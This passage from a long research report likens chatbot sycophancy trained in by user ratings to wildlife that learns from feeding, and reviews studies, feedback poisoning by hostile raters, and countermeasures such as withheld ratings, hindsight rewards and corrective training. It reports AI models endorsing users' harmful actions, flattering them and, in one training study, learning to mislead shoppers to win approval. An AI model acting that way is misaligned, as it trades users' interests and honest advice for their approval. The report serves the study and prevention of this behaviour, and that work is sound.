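| Frequent updates to shared weights | Those of all users whose data the company trains on | Everyone's | Cursor reported updates as often as every five hours in March 2026 | A population fed by crowds |

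Shared memory falls between personal and pooled feedback and is the least familiar of the three. The Memory Company's system, Spark, makes a lesson from one agent available to every agent connected to the same store. Tablan and colleagues found that each of two models did better with notes the other had written. Useful lessons can therefore carry over from one model to another, and harmful ones presumably can too. Another design, *Synergy* (2026), would score an agent's stored experiences using signals from its conversations with users, which would let casual approval affect memory more directly.

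When a user rewards flattery through personal memory, that user is the one who gets flattered, just as one household that feeds an animal also puts up with its begging. One person is enough to train the behaviour, so the claim that uncoordinated people can jointly train it doesn't apply here. Other people can still be harmed, as the clients with the decluttering guide would be.

When assistants keep notes about their users, each user can condition their own assistant. If most users thank their assistants for agreeing with them, most could end up with a flattering assistant, even if the company never trains on their approval. A company that tested its model without any user's notes would miss this.

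## Why people reward behaviour that later does harm

Users can train a chatbot to flatter them only if they approve of its flattery. Experiments suggest that many people do, particularly when it takes the form of agreement and they don't recognise it as flattery.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts about social situations. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

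| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions, including deception and self-harm | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. If it were a ratio, the models would have endorsed about 58% of the actions in the first row, but a chart caption in The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the 11 models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate of 39%.

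The 0% for Reddit posts results from how the researchers chose the posts, and doesn't mean that every reader condemned the poster. The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 replies to the requests for advice counted, so the 87% applies only to those.

How sycophantic an AI appears also depends on which people it is compared with. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes a letter to Science in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of the signals used in training. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single group of people is a perfect comparison, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their human judges were strangers with no stake in the dispute. Friends might side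 with the user more often, or they might be franker because they have to live with the consequences.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, but they did not know about that verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much an endorsing reply changed participants' ratings compared with a critical one.

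| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

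Yet people preferred the endorsing replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and rated their own likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. If they had been using a chatbot with a thumbs-up button, many would presumably have rewarded the answer that made them less likely to apologise.

These experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as endorsement. The experiments also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

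Participants often did not notice that the chatbot was overly agreeable. Stanford University (2026) suggests this is because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead endorsed them in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants often described such replies as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment endorsement had more influence on people who thought its source was objective.

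### Whether immediate approval predicts later benefit

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They assigned each person to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

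After each conversation, people who used the agreeable chatbot felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. A rating at that moment would have favoured the agreeable chatbot. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

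The difference is small, and the agreeable chatbot's users did not spend less time with others. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement was likely to be unwise, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use. They think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort.

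Continued use of a chatbot is also an uncertain sign that it benefits the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials in which 3,534 people used chatbots that tried, to varying degrees, to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, "liking" (how much people enjoyed the conversations) and "wanting" (how much they desired to continue) diverged. The chatbots did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. This is a problem for any company that treats continued use as approval, as Meta did when it chose heart reactions for training. But people found chatbots that made moderate attempts to bond more appealing than those that tried less or harder.

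In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked for later benefits from a single conversation. They had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies as a comparison. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. The hobby group felt better than the others just after the conversation, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who used people's immediate mood to decide between the two kinds of conversation would have chosen the hobby chat for a benefit that did not last.

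The researchers also compared people's immediate ratings with what they later did. Ratings of how valuable, safe or concrete the advice seemed did not reliably predict whether people followed it. Their stated intention to follow it did, and how surprising they found it was a weaker predictor. Overall sycophancy made no clear difference, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following advice more often. This comes close to testing what a rating can predict, but following advice is not the same as benefiting from it, and people reported their own behaviour.

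Ratings of Claude come from ordinary use, unlike the data from these experiments. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations, but they could detect the regret behind some low ratings only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message drafted by Claude, lost a friend over it a month later and never mentioned it again would still count as satisfied. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed kept believing them.

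The same study gives some reason to think that a company's reward model need not be as flawed as its users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues generated many answers to 360 prompts written to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement. They then picked the answers scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not change the share of undesirable ones much in either direction, whereas users appeared to prefer them.

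### Who leaves ratings

In its summary of that study, Anthropic says that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably helpful or notably bad, so the ratings probably overrepresent both extremes. *Feedback by Design*, by an unrelated team (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), investigates why most people give no feedback. It cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained any feedback, even counting written remarks such as "wrong".

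The team interviewed 16 people. When a chatbot made a mistake, many of them repeated the request, started again or fixed the answer themselves. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong. Four people were uncomfortable that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear, and three of them had not known they could give it feedback. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how a dislike of flattery can fail to reach the developer.

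People who do rate may also be too generous. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' explicit ratings with the opinions they expressed in interviews about the same chatbots. The ratings were much more lenient, and the two were only weakly correlated. But a language model scored the interviews, and its errors could account for part of the mismatch.

### When people dislike flattery

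Not everyone prefers a chatbot that agrees with them. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, far more than the third expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited the usefulness of the advice as their reason.

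Users' own accounts are similarly divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users. In about 9% of the discussions, people worried that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts or bad decisions, and in about 1% they said its constant approval made its feedback impossible to trust. Others valued the approval as emotional support, and some compared it to techniques therapists use.

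People may dislike an obsequious manner more than uncritical agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people easily distinguished very sycophantic chatbots from restrained ones. The more obsequious a chatbot seemed, the less people trusted it, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. But excitement was associated with higher trust, and uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. If ratings follow trust, training on them could remove the obsequiousness but leave the uncritical agreement, which is harder to notice.

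People may reward sycophancy even when they notice it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, and also more trustworthy and convincing. Yet donations did not differ between the groups, so an adviser can win people's approval without changing their behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues, which mostly measured what people said they would do.

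*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices using chatbots to solve problems with right answers, found that users largely failed to notice sycophancy, such as a chatbot agreeing with their mistakes. One participant who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Someone who blames themselves has little reason to give the chatbot a thumbs-down. A few participants, however, had learned from other chatbots that a very upbeat, agreeable tone could mean the answer was wrong.

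### Why people feed wild animals

People who feed wild animals also tend to mean well, according to researchers who studied the elephants at Udawalawe. UC San Diego reports that the researchers think tourists enjoy the encounter and may believe they are helping. Many, especially foreign visitors, think Asian elephants are as docile as pets and go too close to take photographs. These are the researchers' impressions, and the feeders might give other reasons or have motives they would not admit.

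*Ecological consequences and social drivers of human-wildlife interactions* (Senigaglia, 2020) reports questionnaire responses from Bunbury, where a state-licensed tourism programme feeds a small number of wild dolphins. Tourists wanted close encounters and were also concerned about the dolphins' welfare. But only 38% of the calves of fed mothers survived to weaning age, compared with 77% of the calves of other mothers. Some respondents may have overstated their concern, since it is easy to express on a questionnaire. But even a sincere visitor who watches a healthy adult take a fish would not see that her calf is less likely to survive.

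A tourist who feeds an elephant enjoys its approach, just as a user who rewards a flattering chatbot enjoys feeling understood. The harm isn't obvious to either of them because it comes later or falls on someone else, such as a farmer whose crops the elephant raids or a friend to whom the user never apologises.

Chatbot users, however, are often among the people harmed. A tourist may never learn what happened to the elephant, but a user who follows bad advice has to live with the result. Users therefore have a stronger reason than tourists to change what they reward, provided they connect the result with the advice. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot told them they were right might blame the friend instead. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this in a further study of 1,099 people and found that a single agreeable conversation did not make users blame the other person more. But even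 a user who later sees the mistake has already given the thumbs-up, which still counts as approval unless the developer asks again once the outcome is known.

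## Wildlife measures that prevent unwanted rewards, and their counterparts in AI

A ranger who catches a visitor feeding a deer is too late to stop the deer from learning from that meal, but an AI company can still choose not to train on thumbs-ups it has already collected.

Because of this control, an AI measure can sound like a wildlife measure but work quite differently. A real counterpart must meet two conditions. First, it must act at the same point in the chain that leads from reward to harm: a person gives a reward, the reward reaches the animal or model, its behaviour changes, and people notice the change or suffer from it. Second, there must be evidence that it works in AI, because success with bears is not evidence that a measure will work with chatbots.

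### Locked bins and withheld ratings

A bear-resistant bin keeps food from bears even though people go on producing rubbish. Leaving ratings out of training similarly lets users go on rating answers without rewarding the model. Meta's heart experiment supports this, since needless goodbyes were rarest in the version that gave hearts no weight. Withholding ratings also has one advantage over the bins, because a company can do it without its users' help, while Durango's bins depended on residents to latch them.

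A company that wants some of the benefit of ratings can cap their weight instead. According to the training formula, flattery will not increase as long as:

rating weight × flattery's lead in ratings ≤ quality weight × candour's lead in quality

In the invented case used earlier, those leads were 1.0 and 0.5, so the rating weight must not exceed half the quality weight. A rating weight of 0.30 is safe when the quality weight is 0.70, but if the developer lowers the quality weight to 0.55, the limit falls to 0.275 and 0.30 is too high. The developer therefore has to recheck the cap whenever another signal changes, and probably for different kinds of conversation too, since users may want flattery more when they share a poem than when they ask about a tax return.

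Withholding ratings cannot remove sycophancy that has other causes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

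These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on ratings from a product's live users, so the results don't show what would happen if training weighted thumbs-ups heavily. But they suggest that a company could ignore every user rating and still release a model that flatters users.

### Feeding bans and limits on what counts

Bans and fines are meant to stop people from giving the reward. Their effect depends on enforcement, which is often weak. Dubois and Fraser (2013), in *A Framework to Evaluate Wildlife Feeding*, reviewed the bylaws of all 155 municipalities in British Columbia, Canada. They found that 72% had no bylaw against feeding wildlife or on managing attractants such as rubbish, and that authorities issued few fines.

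AI companies can discard a reward after the user has given it, so they don't need bans or fines. *WildReward* (2026) describes a set of about 186,000 training examples drawn from users' reactions in real conversations. The paper reports that users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, so it treats such complaints as a source of error. It also drops reactions that gave no clear signal.

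Kongsilp set a stricter rule for simulated customers. A language model first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort did not count as clear verdicts. If the reaction passed this check, the model scored the attempt from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right.

Filters like these act after a reward is given but before the model learns from it, so they are more like a lock than a ban. They work only if they can recognise bad rewards, which was the weak point of the filters Kongsilp and Meta tried.

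### Limiting one person's influence

Feeding wildlife at a single home can do a lot of damage. In 2011, officials in Christina Lake, a small town in British Columbia, killed 24 black bears after about ten years of illegal feeding at a private home. Dubois and Fraser report that residents knew about the feeding but did not see it as a serious harm to the animals.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one hostile user's votes could change what a small model told everyone, and that the number of bad votes mattered more than their share. If that holds for larger models, a company cannot rely on millions of honest ratings to outweigh a few hundred dishonest ones. It would also have to limit how many ratings from one source enter training.

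Another defence is to combine ratings so that extreme ratings have less influence. Suppose ten people score flattery relative to candour. Nine give it −1 and one, who wants to sway the result, gives it +20. The mean is +1.1, which favours flattery. The median is −1, and the tenth person cannot change it by exaggerating further.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with one existing training method, a single rater who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that if a method ensures that none of *k* raters can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit to the raters. The proof of this limit treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always select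 one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options.

Their compromise reduces what raters can gain by lying but doesn't rule lying out. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

This method would be hard to apply to casual ratings because it needs many comparisons from each person. One term in its error limit is proportional to *k* / √*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term constant. Most chatbot users rate very few answers, so the method is better suited to a panel of regular raters.

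Other researchers have tried to make training itself tolerate errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods that withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. It also cites a proof that it may take many added false preferences to mislead a model, so the danger probably varies with the training method. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small amount of clean feedback to correct a reward model trained on noisy feedback.

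However, a median does not correct a preference that most raters share. If six of the ten raters honestly give flattery +1 and the other four give it −1, the median is +1. Robust aggregation therefore protects against hostile or unusual raters, but not against many well-meaning people rewarding the same behaviour, as happens when people feed deer. A small amount of clean feedback could help with a shared bias if the people who supply it do not have that bias.

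### Warnings and rating prompts

Visitor education tries to change what people do before they reward an animal. Similarly, an AI company could warn users about the chatbot or ask for ratings more carefully.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each person talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take that person's side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

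The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to return to it, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably made people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The strongest warning may still have made people slightly less sure that they were right, since the 95% interval for that effect ran from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02.

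How people would rate the answers matters more for training. The strongest warning lowered their opinion of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations, so it might slightly reduce thumbs-ups for flattery. Future versions might then flatter a little less, but the person reading the warning would be about as badly advised as before.

Companies could also make it clearer what a rating means. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 products with AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. These products almost always invited complaints, but asked for praise less often or in less detail. The researchers then tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users. Some thought a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the answer on the screen, while others thought it applied to the whole feature. Some also looked for another way to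 report serious problems, such as harmful content, instead of using the thumbs. A company that treats every thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a rating of one answer will misread some of them.

Rewording the question can change people's judgements, at least in a simple game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare routes for a vehicle that lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers wanted some people to judge a route by the points it had already earned, and others by how far it departed from the best possible play. The rewording moved choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings.

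Notices and prompts act at the same point as visitor education, but the evidence for them is weak. Nobody in these studies trained a chatbot on the improved ratings to test whether it flattered less. As with the signs on Aspen's dumpsters, a sensible message may change very little.

### Licensed feeding and chosen raters

Some wildlife authorities allow feeding but control who does it and how, as at Monkey Mia. Dubois and Fraser propose judging a feeding programme by how well people can control it and by its effects on conservation and on the animals' welfare. By these standards, they found that feeding for research or wildlife management is generally acceptable, but feeding by tourists or passers-by generally isn't.

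Paying and instructing raters is a counterpart, since it also changes who gives the reward. Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained annotators compared replies, marked unjustified refusals and repetitive phrases, and rewrote poor answers. A reward model trained on their comparisons supplied the main reward. The team removed comparisons in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis than the other, so that the model would not learn to favour length or emojis.

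The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-ups, love emojis and whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They considered these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They eventually used only thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and only to help choose examples for further training. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

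These results show that a company can improve a product without making users' reactions the main reward, but not that using raters chosen by the company reduces flattery. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a flattering reply may well be engaging. Choosing the raters helps less if the company asks them to reward the wrong qualities.

Training raters has had mixed results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught small groups to judge routes by one of the two standards, and their choices moved closer to it. Only the simpler standard carried over to a new game with different rules, perhaps because learning the more demanding one had tired people. Showing raters how a system behaves may be easier. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video significantly changed people's preferences.

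### Alternative food and better signals

Managers sometimes provide food elsewhere so that animals have less reason to approach people. Dubois and Fraser mention nature reserves where staff feed the animals for this purpose, though visitors may still interact with them. Alternative food works if it leaves the animal less hungry. A chatbot has no hunger, so an additional reward signal helps only if it scores answers differently from the users' ratings. Better reward signals therefore don't count as a counterpart to alternative food, though they include some of the most promising preventive measures.

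One such measure is to ask for a rating after the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which uses simulated consequences instead. After a conversation, a language model predicts what the user would do next and what would happen, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation.

An invented example shows why this discourages lying. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer doesn't have it. Suppose that buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. Let *p* be how likely the customer thinks it is, after talking to the chatbot, that the television is suitable. Let *s* be the same probability in a simulation that ignores what the chatbot said. The expected score for a purchase is then:

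rated immediately: 2*p* − 1

rated after a simulated outcome: 2*s* − 1

If the chatbot lies and raises *p* to 0.9, it scores 0.8 immediately. An honest answer that leads to no purchase scores 0. If the simulation correctly sets *s* at 0, the lie scores −1, and persuasion cannot raise *s*. But if the simulation wrongly set *s* at 0.8, any answer that sold the television would score 0.6, whether honest or not.

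Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training but customers made worse choices. Both satisfaction and choices improved when it rated them with hindsight.

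The researchers then had 200 people use two of the shopping chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
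| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. The value of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item.

The benefit is large, and people liked the honest chatbot almost as much from the start. Training on hindsight ratings also slightly reduced sycophancy outside shopping. On a general test, the original model gave sycophantic answers 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

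But shopping with a fixed requirement is easy to simulate, since a list of product features settles whether the customer chose well. Simulating what will happen if someone leaves their partner or opens a café is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations will need more adaptable simulations. Instead of simulating outcomes, a company could ask real users again after a few weeks, though many would not reply.

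Rewards can also be based on written principles. OpenAI said in 2025 that it started from the principles in its Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, and used signals such as thumbs ratings to teach models how to apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges and revises answers according to written principles, and its judgements train the reward model.

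Written instructions can make a model less sycophantic without further training. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the instructed model was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without instructions. Instructions to please the user reduced accuracy to 8.7%.

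The evidence for training AI to follow written principles is less encouraging. Williams and colleagues' filter based on such principles did not clearly improve on simpler filters, and Anthropic's reward model had little effect either way. In the RLHS experiments, training on an AI evaluator's immediate ratings taught the chatbot to mislead customers. Replacing people with an AI judge is therefore not enough. The judge also needs to know what happened and be instructed to assess more than whether the user is pleased.

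### Tagging and monitoring

Biologists in Dublin tag fawns so that they can tell which deer start to beg. Developers can do something similar by giving each version of a model the same tests. Unlike the biologists, they can also retest earlier versions.

Yang and colleagues' results show that one test for sycophancy is not enough. Between the end of pretraining and the final version, SmolLM3's score for abandoning a correct answer when the user objected fell from 65.9% to 42.6%, but its score for protecting users' self-image rose from 41.2% to 74.5%. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that training had made the model less sycophantic.

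Developers also need to test after every stage of training. Another model, OLMo 3, echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after the final stage. That stage rewarded answers that a program could check, which most people would not expect to cause flattery.

Staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first, can catch faults that tests miss. But a company that judges the model only by those users' approval may repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025. A week-long trial may also be too short to reveal the kind of harm found in the three-week study of agreeable chatbots.

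Wildlife monitoring has a counterpart in AI, and Cursor's discovery that its model was asking needless questions is evidence that monitoring works there. It prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, though. Before the April 2025 failure, OpenAI ran tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It later promised to change this.

| Wildlife measure | AI measure | Same point in the chain? | Evidence in AI | Verdict |
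|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked food | Withholding ratings or capping their weight | Yes | Good, from a live test | Real counterpart |
| Bans and fines | Discarding some ratings | No, it acts after the user gives the reward | Mixed | Closer to a lock |
| Visitor education | Warnings and clearer rating prompts | Yes | Weak | Unproven |
| Licensed feeding | Chosen and instructed raters | Yes | Moderate for product quality, little on flattery | Real counterpart, with its effect on flattery unproven |
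| Alternative food | Hindsight ratings and written principles | No, a model has no hunger to satisfy | Good for hindsight in shopping, mixed for principles | Useful, but not a counterpart |
| Tagging and monitoring | Sycophancy tests, staged release and tracking | Yes | Good for finding faults | Real counterpart if someone acts on it |

### What prevention costs

A company that ignores its users loses information that only they have. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed it in 26% without and 53% with.

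AI judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on such a judge instead of user feedback would discard many good corrections.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the user's complaint, which favours the revision made with access to that complaint. Their automatic verdicts on real conversations also agreed only weakly with human checks. Still, some of the advantage is probably real, because the complaint also helped when the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right correction. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) likewise reports that training on shoppers' feedback worked better than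 having the agent correct itself.

A company could check users' complaints for real faults and train on corrected answers, rather than training on every reaction or ignoring them all. That would keep much of the complaints' information without rewarding the model simply for pleasing people. But somebody has to do the checking, because users also complain about justified refusals and unwelcome truths.

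Checking takes time, as does waiting for consequences, so a company that did either could hardly update its model as often as Cursor did. Slower improvement can also harm users, for instance by leaving a known fault in place for longer.

Preventive measures also raise the question of who decides what users should want. Someone who asks for encouragement after a bad day may know what they need, and a company that discounts their thumbs-up is overruling them. This objection is strongest when the answer affects nobody else, and weaker when users' ratings are pooled for training, because one person's taste for praise then changes the answers that others get. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI has proposed, would respect individual tastes without training everyone's model on them, but it would not protect people who choose flattery.

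Commercial pressure may be the hardest drawback to avoid. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss public policy with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 use it to improve their emails. People rated the version instructed to be accurate as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, including the ordinary version. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a company may gain little by adding flattery but get lower ratings by removing it. The accurate version also did not lead to significantly better emails, which would have given the company a reason to accept lower ratings.

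The RLHS results suggest that honesty need not be unpopular, since people were almost equally satisfied with both shopping chatbots at first. But those shoppers wanted a fact about a product, whereas the people discussing policy had their own opinions to defend. A company that sells a chatbot for both purposes may find that honesty loses it customers only in policy discussions.

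## Whether learned behaviour can be undone without removing the model

A developer whose chatbot has learned to flatter can try several remedies before retiring it. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Nearest wildlife practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The standing instructions | The weights | Guarding a campsite every night |
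| Deleting memories | Notes about a user | The weights | None |
| Corrective training | The weights, through new examples or rewards | Sometimes the old behaviour in particular settings | Aversive conditioning |
| Editing or unlearning | Selected weights or internal activity | Often enough for quick relearning | None |
| Rollback | All the weights, by restoring a saved version | Ratings, stored notes and effects on users | None |
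| Retirement | Which model people can use | The rewards that shaped the model | Removing the animal |

### Changing what the model reads

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Changing it is quick, which is why OpenAI did so the night before it began its April 2025 rollback. But this does not change the model's weights, so the flattery returns if someone removes the instruction. Other companies that build products on the model usually write their own system prompts, so their customers would not get the correction.

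Deleting memories removes only the behaviour those memories added. In the study of 38 students, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic about 30% of the time even without a memory profile. The user may also have to delete old conversations if the assistant can still search them.

### Retraining the model to stop flattering

Corrective training gives the model new examples or rewards that favour candid answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The developer then trains it to give the same answer when a user says they prefer a wrong one. The developer should generate these answers with the current model, because answers saved from an older model can teach outdated abilities and standards.

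The risk is that the model becomes stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates separately:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned without evidence / answers that were correct at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after seeing evidence / answers that were wrong at first

Good corrective training makes a model yield less to pressure without making it update less on evidence. The researchers trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when the user presented it as their own claim. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model improved on both measures. Training for both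 goals at once helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set, the two measures still did not both improve. Qwen3-8B, which had seldom yielded before, yielded more on all four question sets after being trained not to yield.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar pattern in much stronger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that a user suggested 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good information. Some models may change their answers less readily than others, but instructing a single model to resist users' mistakes also made it less willing to accept reliable sources.

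The researchers argue that these models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, and are not just seeking approval. The models followed users' false claims about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. If the researchers are right, some sycophancy is a useful ability misapplied, and a developer cannot simply train it away.

Overshoot may be avoidable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that yielding and self-correction rise and fall together only when a model has no room to finish its reasoning. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested a method that trains models to reason before answering. When a model got a question wrong and the user hesitantly offered the right answer, the model accepted it 65 to 80% of the time. The models also resisted sycophancy well.

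### Whether the old behaviour comes back

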